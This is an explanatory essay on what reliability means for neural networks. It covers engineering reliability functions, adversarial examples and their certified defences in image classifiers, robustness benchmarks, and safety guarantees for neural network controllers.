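# What reliability means for neural networks that generate, control and perceive

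## What does "reliable" mean for a machine, and why is a neural network a hard case?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that an item performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. The US military gave the word this sense in the 1940s, when the vacuum tubes in its radar sets kept failing. The term has since spread to software and to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition, some robot control and most generative AI. Researchers call a network reliable when the music it composes keeps to the rules they set, when the robot it steers stays upright, or when it still recognises a photograph that someone has tampered with. These may be different properties, and perhaps none of them is reliability in the original engineering sense.

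### The engineering definition

Take a lamp, and write T for the time at which it first fails. Its reliability function is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the lamp is still burning after t hours. NIST's *Reliability or survival function*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, also gives the complement, F(t) = 1 − R(t), which is the probability that the lamp has failed by then. If R(1000) = 0.9, about nine in ten such lamps burn past a thousand hours.

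An average lifetime can hide most of the reliability curve, and the whole curve matters. *Reliability*, a short NASA tutorial by Adams, gives the example of two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. Manufacturer A's products fail at a constant rate, which gives R(t) = e^(−t/100). The lifetimes of manufacturer B's products follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a 10-hour job, A's product has a reliability of 0.905 and B's 0.988, so roughly one in ten of A's products fails, against one in eighty of B's. The two curves cross at about 121 hours, and A's product is more reliable for any longer job.

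### Four blanks

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a failure, among other things. Adams treats a reliability statement as complete only when it gives the function, the conditions, the period and the probability.

Adams points out that the customer has to define a machine's function, and that the same performance may be a success for one customer and a failure for another. A pump that moves 40 litres a minute is working if its owner needs 30 and has failed if its owner needs 50. T differs between the two cases even though the pump is the same.

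The conditions are the circumstances in which the promise holds, such as whether the water is clean or gritty and whether the machine sits in a cool room or a boiler house. For software, the conditions are mostly the inputs users give it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard term "operational profile" for the probability distribution of a program's inputs in actual use. The same program can be very reliable under one operational profile and unreliable under another.

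Engineers measure a lamp's reliability over a period of hours. For a car starter, hours make little sense, so they count demands (turns of the key) instead. They also count demands for a nuclear plant's protection system, which is idle most of the time but has to work when needed.

The classical definition measures reliability as a probability, which someone has to estimate from data. Adams gives the example of an aircraft navigation radio with a reliability of 0.9991 over the next ten hours of flight, and notes that a fuller statement would add a confidence interval. An alternative is to require a guarantee that covers every case within the stated conditions, however rare. Much of the research on neural networks aims at this worst-case requirement.

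### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The input goes in as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A first layer of the network combines those numbers in weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and hands a new list to the next layer. Huang (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Reliability of Inference Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Caltech, writes the step as

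ηₙ = f(ηₙ₋₁, θₙ),

where ηₙ is the list of numbers at layer n (the "hidden state") and θₙ stands for that layer's parameters. The last layer's list is the output. Because each layer works on the results of the one before, a small error in the input can grow on its way through.

A training program, not a person, sets the network's parameters. It runs the network on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference.

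The same basic technology can do quite different jobs. A classifier assigns its input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action that changes it. For example, a network that balances a Segway receives the tilt and speed as input and sends a command to the motors. The command changes the tilt, and the new tilt becomes the controller's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it means that a controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. A generative model produces something new, such as text, an image or a piece of music, usually with some randomness, so the same request can yield many results. Diffusion models, the generative models in Huang's thesis, start with pure noise and remove it step by step until an image or a tune is left.

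Real products combine these jobs and add others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also lists agents, which call software tools and carry out multi-step plans, and teams of agents that hand work to one another.

### Why "failure" has no ready definition

Engineers specify what a pump must do before they build it, but developers often train a neural network without a full specification and use examples instead. They might train a cat classifier on ten thousand photographs because nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what counts as a picture of a cat. If anyone could, an ordinary program would do. The training data may not settle whether the classifier has failed if it answers "cat" to a lynx, a bronze statue of a cat, or a tail disappearing behind a curtain.

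Reliability engineers have already met a milder form of this difficulty. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. They judge correctness by what the system is for, so a system can comply with a faulty written specification and still fail. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes should be rare in conventional software, but a trained network often has no written specification to comply with.

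One response is to write a new function for each kind of system. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) does this, and for generative AI the function is to produce outputs that are "trustworthy, factual, safe, and contextually appropriate". These criteria are hard to dispute, but it is hard to see how two engineers would agree on whether a paragraph of generated text meets them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, make agreement easier. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) observes that laws, standards and customers determine what performance means for a technical system, whereas the test tasks determine it for an AI system. A benchmark makes failures countable by replacing what the user wanted with what the benchmark's makers were able to mark.

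Pan and colleagues think most of the classical definition still applies, provided that engineers state the failure definition, the operating conditions and the evidence together. They would also count some bad processes as failures, such as taking an unauthorised action on the way to a correct answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, are more doubtful, at least about agents built on language models. They argue that the classical formula assumes a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure, and that none of these assumptions holds for such agents. They instead measure several aspects of behaviour and present the result as a working substitute for the classical quantity.

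Their argument is strongest for the most open-ended tasks, such as those of an agent that may encounter any web page and any instruction. The network on the Segway has a much narrower job, and if the Segway falls over, something has clearly failed. We can often specify part of what a network should do even when we cannot specify all of it.

### Faults that do not come from wear

A neural network's parameters don't change with use, unlike a lamp's filament, which thins, or a pump's bearings, which wear down. Unless someone retrains the network, any fault in it was already there when training ended. Avižienis and colleagues call these development faults, as opposed to physical ones. Many of them are what they call "solid", meaning that the same trigger reproduces them every time. If a classifier with no randomness in it labels a particular photograph of a husky "wolf", it will give that photograph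 the same label every time, and so will every copy of the classifier.

This makes the probability in the definition look odd. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) stress in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that software does not fail at random the way hardware does. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, any randomness has to come from the inputs. T is then the time when someone first shows the classifier a picture it gets wrong, and the distribution of T depends on the operational profile as much as on the network. The same classifier could have very different reliability in a kennel and in a fish market.

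There are two complications. The first is that generative models contain randomness by design, so the same request may succeed once and fail five minutes later. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting that governs random choice (the "temperature") at zero for all models that expose it, and agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. They attributed the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. The second complication is that the world changes after a network is trained. A classifier trained on street scenes from before electric scooters became common now works under conditions its training never covered.

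### Accuracy, robustness and safety

People often use three other words as if they meant the same as reliability.

Accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right, and it doesn't measure consistency. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. An office could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do. If the second agent's runs are independent, its chance of getting a given task right five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04.

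Robustness is the stability of some aspect of performance when a named condition changes within a named range. It doesn't measure how good the performance was to begin with. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust to noise. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness to rewording as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. By that measure, an agent that gets 30% right under both wordings scores 1, while an agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, though most people would still choose the second agent.

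Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and reliability as the continuity of correct service. A system can have either without the other. A Segway that won't switch on is very safe but provides no service. Dulac and colleagues describe the opposite case, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software registered these as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The craft crashed even though its legs and software had both performed correctly.

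### Three definitions

Huang opens the thesis with a definition of reliability for each of three fields:

- In generative modelling, a model is reliable if its output is consistent with the rules that guide the generation.
- In control, a controller is reliable if it maintains its safety guarantees under perturbations, such as uneven ground beneath a Segway or gusts of wind around a drone.
- In visual perception, a system is reliable if it still makes correct predictions when something perturbs its input, including changes to an image too slight for a person to notice.

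These definitions relate to the vocabulary above in different ways. The definition for control makes safety the required function, which removes the distinction between safety and reliability that engineers insist on elsewhere. The one for perception adds correctness to robustness, which rules out a classifier that always answers "cat". The one for generation mentions rules but no disturbances. None specifies a time period or a probability. All three get around the missing requirement by covering only a part of the network's job that somebody can state.

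Huang's thesis connects generation, control and perception through inference dynamics, its term for the way a network carries a hidden state step by step from input to output. This is a similarity in how the networks work, and it leaves open whether reliability demands the same thing of each. In all three cases, a reliable system does what someone requires of it under stated conditions, but the same is true of a reliable pump. If the three share a more specific meaning of reliability, it should be possible to write their demands as one, or at least to carry a proof or a measurement from one field to the next.

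## When is an image classifier reliable under noisy input?

For visual perception, Huang's definition requires a system to keep making correct predictions when its input is perturbed. To check this, an engineer must decide how large the perturbation may be and whether it comes from chance or from an opponent. The source matters because a classifier that rarely errs under random noise may err on every image that an opponent has altered.

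Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a frog or a lorry. A picture has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness between 0 and 1, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which are the picture's coordinates in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. The usual measure of a perturbation is its length in this space (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), though many tests instead limit the largest change to any single number.

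### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014). Szegedy's group found that image classifiers misclassified altered pictures that people could not tell from the originals.

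An attacker who knows the network's parameters can find these changes with fairly little computation. For each of the 3,072 inputs, the attacker uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would increase the network's error. The attacker then nudges every input in its direction, recalculates the directions and repeats, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

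The standard defence, adversarial training, runs an attack like this on the training images and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered versions. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over the training images of

max loss(x + δ, y; θ), over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label, the double bars stand for the size of the perturbation and ε is the largest size allowed. The attack only approximates the maximum. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much harder to fool, but it proves nothing about the result. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against the known attacks and then loses ground to stronger or better-tuned ones.

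### Stable answers and correct answers

A classifier f is locally robust at an image x₀, within a distance ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) point out in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that this covers only the images someone has chosen to check. But they consider global robustness, which extends it to all possible inputs, too strong to be useful in practice.

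The formula for local robustness doesn't include the true label, so a classifier that gives every image the same answer satisfies it everywhere. A more sensible network can also be stable but wrong on some images. Brau and colleagues warn that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a proof of local robustness guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong on nearby images.

Stability alone is still useful in some applications. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives the example of an insurer that uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for a policy. If a rejected customer complains, the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, even though it may be hard to say what the correct decision was.

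A photograph of a frog does have a correct label, and researchers usually want the classifier to find it. They therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and around which it is also locally robust:

Acc(f, ε) = P( f(X) = Y and f is locally robust at X within ε ),

where X is a random test image and Y its correct label. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and is stable around 70 of the 100. If its ten mistakes are all among the stable images, its robust accuracy is 60%. With ε = 0, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows. This is probably the closest formal counterpart to Huang's definition.

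Robust accuracy can rarely be computed exactly. Deciding whether an ordinary network is locally robust at a given image is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Researchers instead find upper and lower limits. An attack gives an upper limit, because every failure it finds is real but it may miss others. A certificate, a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label, gives a lower limit, because the network may also be stable around images where the proof fails.

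### The worst change and a typical change

A simple linear classifier shows how much more damage noise chosen by an opponent can do than random noise. It computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, w·x + b, and answers "frog" if the result is positive and "lorry" otherwise. If w and b are scaled so that w has length 1, an image's score is its signed distance from the flat decision boundary. For example, a frog image with a score of 0.5 is 0.5 from the boundary.

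An adversary can reach the boundary by moving the image straight towards it, with a change of length 0.5. If the weights are all about the same size, this changes each input by 0.5/√3072, or 0.009, which is about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

We could instead add random noise, drawn independently for each input from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is about 25 brightness steps, so the picture would look grainy. The typical length of this perturbation is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, which is eleven times what the adversary needed. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary affects the score, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1. The label flips only if it exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If a camera took 30 pictures a second of this frog, with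 fresh noise in each, the classifier would mislabel one about every 32 hours.

Resistance to noise is a weaker requirement than resistance to an adversary if the noise can never be larger than ε, but not in general. Another classifier might answer "frog" only inside a ball of radius 1 around the same image. An adversary would then need a change of length 1, twice as long as before, but noise with a typical length of 5.5 would almost always move the image outside the ball. Against an adversary, this classifier does better than the one with the flat boundary, but it does far worse under noise. Since the two tests can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders, they amount to two definitions of reliability.

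The definition for noise is probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image x with correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a random perturbation of size at most γ from a stated distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares f(x + δ) with f(x) instead of with y, so the difference between stability and correctness comes up again. A user can also set a tolerance ρ and accept an image if PR is at least 1 − ρ.

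Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety, which only requires keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) illustrates the difference with medical scans from imperfect equipment. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of the scans but often fail on the rest under random noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations across all scans, even if an adversary could fool it on many more of them.

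Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of the noise, just as software reliability depends on the operational profile. Wang and colleagues think this distribution usually can't be modelled exactly. They found that networks trained on one kind of noise also did well on others, and that a single random perturbation per training image was often enough. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) instead builds on adversarial training, weighting each adversarial example in proportion to e^(−c·loss), where c is a positive constant, so that the most extreme examples count least. It reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

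### A certificate from a limit on sensitivity

A certificate has to cover infinitely many altered images without testing each one. One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change as the image changes.

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r can never move the list of scores by more than L × r. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the network, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. A perturbation has to close this gap before it can change the label. The shortest way to do so is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list of scores by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2. To achieve that, the input has to move by at least

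M / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.9 and L = 1, this safe radius is 0.64. The calculation needs only one run of the network.

The difficulty is finding L, the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that every network made of standard layers, apart from the attention layers in most language models, has such a constant, but that nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers could double a perturbation, the bound would be about a million, and a margin of 0.9 would certify robustness only to minuscule perturbations.

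Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot enlarge a perturbation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and operations that shift some of the numbers to neighbouring positions in the image. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Training then has to produce large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives certificates that are correct but cover perturbations too small to be useful.

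A large margin is also uninformative without a limit on the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which means that no smaller change can alter its classification.

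The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that computes the certificate rounds its numbers and may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one well-known method. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the program certified 98.42% of the test images within a distance of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed. A common shortcut for computing L is also risky because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the safe radius too large.

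### A certificate from a vote

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose parameters are secret. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the same for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the outcome of the vote stays the same within the radius

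(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90 to 10, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is again 0.64.

This works because the distance to a flat boundary can be calculated from the share of noisy copies that keep their label. With noise of 0.1 per input, all but 3 in 10 million copies of the frog kept their label. That share corresponds to five standard deviations, and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary is provably the worst case, so whatever shape the network's regions have, the boundary of the voting procedure is at least as far away as this calculation gives.

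Estimating p_A from a finite number of copies limits the radius. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. More noise would increase the radius but make the picture harder to recognise. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing also needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which has confined most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer. They also object that a small share of the certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false.

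Zhao stresses that randomized smoothing isn't a form of probabilistic robustness, even though it uses random noise. Its certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. The remaining probability is the chance that the certificate is wrong, whereas probabilistic robustness measures the chance of a wrong label.

### How well current classifiers do

The standard test for everyday disturbances is the common corruptions benchmark, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and image compression, to every image in a test set at five strengths and records the error rate. Scher and Trügler report that Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often natural perturbations change the predicted label, and found that networks that resist adversarial examples don't necessarily resist them.

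PRBench gives more recent figures for random pixel noise. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, after three kinds of training. AutoAttack, in the third column, is a widely used combination of four attacks. The noise columns give the average probability of a correct label under uniform random noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per input.

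| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network fails on every attacked image, but weak noise barely affects it, much like the classifier with the flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free".

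That conclusion depends on which images are counted. The noise columns include only images that the network labels correctly without noise, because Zhang and colleagues see no merit in a network that is "robustly wrong". An adversarially trained network's extra mistakes on clean images therefore don't lower its scores in these columns. Multiplying those scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise. By this measure, adversarial training is the worst choice for weak noise, at 83.5%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary training and 93.3% for training with noise. It is the best choice for strong noise, at 79.5%, compared with 44.6% for ordinary training and 66.4% for training with noise.

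The main record of results under attack is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed it in July 2026 and found no entry later than 2024. The next table compares RobustBench's best scores with the certified results of Hu and colleagues, which were the best for Lipschitz-bounded networks when they appeared in January 2026. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

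| Images | Perturbation allowed | Evidence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per input | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | AutoAttack | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.42 | Certificate | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per input | AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | length 0.14 | Certificate | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
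| ImageNet | length 1 | Certificate | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Most of these rows are not directly comparable. A change of 8/255 in every one of 3,072 inputs has a length of 1.7, so the first row allows much larger perturbations than the second. The second and third rows are the closest match, and the certified score is over 30 points lower even though the perturbation is slightly smaller. Some of that gap may come from weaknesses that AutoAttack missed, and some from the restrictions a provable design imposes on a network.

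Certificates are improving, but slowly on the easier tests, which use smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the previous best Lipschitz-bounded network in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% of images against perturbations of length 1, and the new best certifies 22.4%. At length 0.14, the gain was only half a percentage point. For attacks on CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. A network that reached 74% needed a little over 10²¹.

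*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses milder attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushes nearly every network without special training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. It also cites the criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the tampering easy to detect.

### Who says the label should stay the same?

Testers compute all these scores on the assumption that a perturbed image has the same correct label as the original. Wang and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example, which compare the network's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the perturbed image. A user would care about the last of these, but nobody has labelled the perturbed images, so testers copy the label from the original.

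This is harmless for a frog and a change of two brightness steps, but less obviously so for the handwritten digits in Tobler and colleagues' demonstration, where the distance was 1.58. Drawing a faint bar across the gap in an open-topped "4", nine pixels long and half as bright as a full stroke, changes the image by a distance of √(9 × 0.5²), or 1.5. Many people would then read the digit as a "9". A network with a valid certificate of 1.58 around the "4" has to keep classifying the image as "4", so the certificate guarantees a mistake. A network that correctly switched to "9" would lose robust accuracy.

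Such a network is too stable, whereas a network fooled by an ordinary adversarial example is too sensitive. Testing with a larger ε exposes more excessive sensitivity but is also more likely to reward excessive stability. The usual benchmarks apply the same ε to every image, although some images need much less change than others before their true category changes. A radiologist might accept a given amount of noise in a scan of a broken leg but reject it in a scan where a tumour covers only a few pixels.

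Random noise raises a similar problem. A lorry photographed in thick enough fog is unrecognisable, and the sensible response is to admit ignorance, but a classifier with ten fixed labels has no label for "unknown".

A mathematical proof can establish that a classifier's answer doesn't change within ε of an input. Someone still has to judge, before the test begins, whether the answer should stay the same across that range, and this depends on what the images show, be it frogs, digits or tumours. Brau and colleagues accept that they can't certify correctness, because that would require access to the true answer while the network is in use, and no current method comes close to this.

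### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the average loss in clean accuracy was 3.5 percentage points for perturbations of length 0.5 and 7.6 for perturbations of 8/255 per input. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. The largest gain over an ordinary counterpart was 0.4 points. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons use an ordinary network of a similar design, where no figure existed for the same one.

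Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that making a classifier robust inherently loses some accuracy. In a simplified version of their argument, each image contains one strong clue, which is either +1 or −1 and points to the right label 95% of the time, and 3,072 weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.054 for frogs and −0.054 for lorries. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but all of them together identify the right label 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will use them. An adversary who may change each clue by 0.108 can give a frog the weak clues of a lorry, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong clue is too large for the adversary to reverse, so a classifier that withstands the attack has to rely on it and is right only 95% of the time.

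*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) replies by challenging the definition of robustness. In the example, the altered frogs have exactly the weak clues that real lorries have, and they count as frogs only because the test keeps the original label. If a perturbation can change which label the evidence supports, the test may be wrong to require the original one.

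Another reply is that the argument applies only when images from different categories can be close together. If any two images with different true labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest such image is perfectly accurate on them and perfectly robust to perturbations of up to ε. The loss would then come from the difficulty of learning such a classifier. There is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which a network reached 97% accuracy under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on new ones, which suggests that it had too little training data. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

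A third group of researchers would relax the requirement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a middle ground that tolerates mistakes on a small share of perturbations, which reduces the conflict with accuracy. The PRBench figures support this, at least for weak noise. Training with random noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 11. But the network trained with noise still scored zero under AutoAttack, so this approach suits only users who don't expect deliberate attacks.

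The losses measured in today's networks don't show that a loss is unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, ambiguous labels probably explain little of the loss, because a change of 8/255 per input seldom makes a frog look like anything else. A shortage of training data seems a likelier cause there, but the estimate of 10³⁰ operations suggests that more data and computing alone won't remove the loss soon.

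## When is a neural network controller reliable?

Huang's definition requires a controller to maintain its safety guarantees when something perturbs the system. A controller's mistakes affect its later inputs, so judging each output separately makes little sense. The requirement has to cover all the consequences of the controller's actions for as long as the machine runs.

### State, action, dynamics and disturbance

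The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment. A pole balancing on its end has two, its angle and the speed at which the angle is changing. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six: two for position, one for tilt, and a speed for each of these. A drone in ordinary space has twelve. The controller π, here a neural network, reads the state and computes an action u = π(x), such as a motor torque. The dynamics f are the physical laws that determine how fast the state changes:

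dx/dt = f(x, u, d).

The disturbance d stands for whatever else acts on the system, such as wind, friction or a passenger shifting their weight. Replacing u with π(x) gives the closed-loop equation.

A state rarely has a single correct action. A Segway that tilts forward by two degrees can recover with a gentle or firm push from the motors, and whether the gentle push is enough depends on what the motors do over the next second. People therefore can't label states with the right action as they label photographs, so robust accuracy has no direct counterpart here. Engineers instead specify a safe set of states that the system is allowed to be in, and let the controller choose its actions.

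### Staying inside a set for good

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, a framework for certifying neural networks, use the standard definition of what the controller then has to achieve. A set S is forward invariant if

x(t) in S implies x(t′) in S, for every later time t′.

The set S is robustly forward invariant if a system that starts in S stays in S under every perturbation up to a stated size. In the notation used for lamps, let T be the time at which the system first leaves S. Then R(t) = 1 for every t, provided that the system starts in S and the perturbations stay within the stated size.

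The definition covers all future time because a system can be safe now even when no action can keep it safe. A car travelling at 28 metres a second (about 100 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs 49 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres away, the car is still in the safe set because it hasn't hit the wall, but no action will keep it there.

The safe set is therefore often not forward invariant, so engineers look for a smaller set inside it that is. For the car, this could be all states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/16 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. If the controller brakes fully at the edge of this smaller set, the car never leaves it. The guarantee applies only to cars that start inside the smaller set, which is why the size of such sets matters so much in this field.

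### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number, the tilt x of a balancing machine in some convenient unit, and

dx/dt = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5.

The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, where x is the tilt. Without control, any tilt doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt, u = −kx, and the task is to choose k.

The tilt can leave the safe set only by passing through 1 or −1. At x = 1 it changes at the rate 1 − k + d, which is at most 1.5 − k. If k is at least 1.5, this rate is never positive, so the tilt cannot grow past 1. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that it cannot fall below −1. The safe set is therefore robustly forward invariant if k ≥ 1.5. A smaller k isn't enough, because a steady push of d = 0.5 would eventually move the tilt past 1.

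The calculation involves only two states, and it replaces simulations of infinitely many starting states and disturbance histories. Each simulation also has to stop at some point. With k = 1.49, a machine that starts upright and meets a constant push of 0.5 crosses the edge after about eight seconds, so a five-second simulation would miss the crossing. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for checking the direction of motion at each state instead of following trajectories.

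A neural network won't compute exactly −kx. Suppose that its output can be wrong by up to e in either direction. The worst rate at x = 1 is then 1 − k + 0.5 + e, and safety requires

k ≥ 1.5 + e.

In this calculation the network's error acts like extra wind, but its effect depends on the state in which it occurs. With k = 2, the machine can tolerate an error of 0.5 at the edge of the safe set. A network that is almost exact at 99% of states but wrong by 0.6 near x = 1 would have a low average error and could still let the machine fall.

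A larger k in the formula is always safer only if the controller reacts continuously. If a computer updates the command ten times a second and holds it in between, k = 25 sends the tilt from 1 to about −1.5 in a single step, and the machine crosses the opposite edge while the motors are still carrying out an outdated command. For controllers that act in steps, engineers therefore have to check every state in the set, because a step from any of them could end outside it.

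### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The edge of a set is two points in one state dimension, a curve in two, and a seven-dimensional surface in eight, so engineers need a compact way to describe the set. They usually use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system evolves. The total energy of a hanging pendulum with friction is such a function.

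The states with V(x) ≤ c, for some constant c, then form a forward invariant set, because V would have to rise for the system to leave it. If V strictly falls everywhere except at the target, the system also approaches the target. The states from which it does so are the region of attraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on certifying controllers, express the condition for a falling V without disturbance in a form equivalent, away from the target, to

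∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

Here ∇V points in the direction V increases fastest, so the inequality means that V decreases as the system moves. We can check the inequality at each state separately, without knowing how the system got there.

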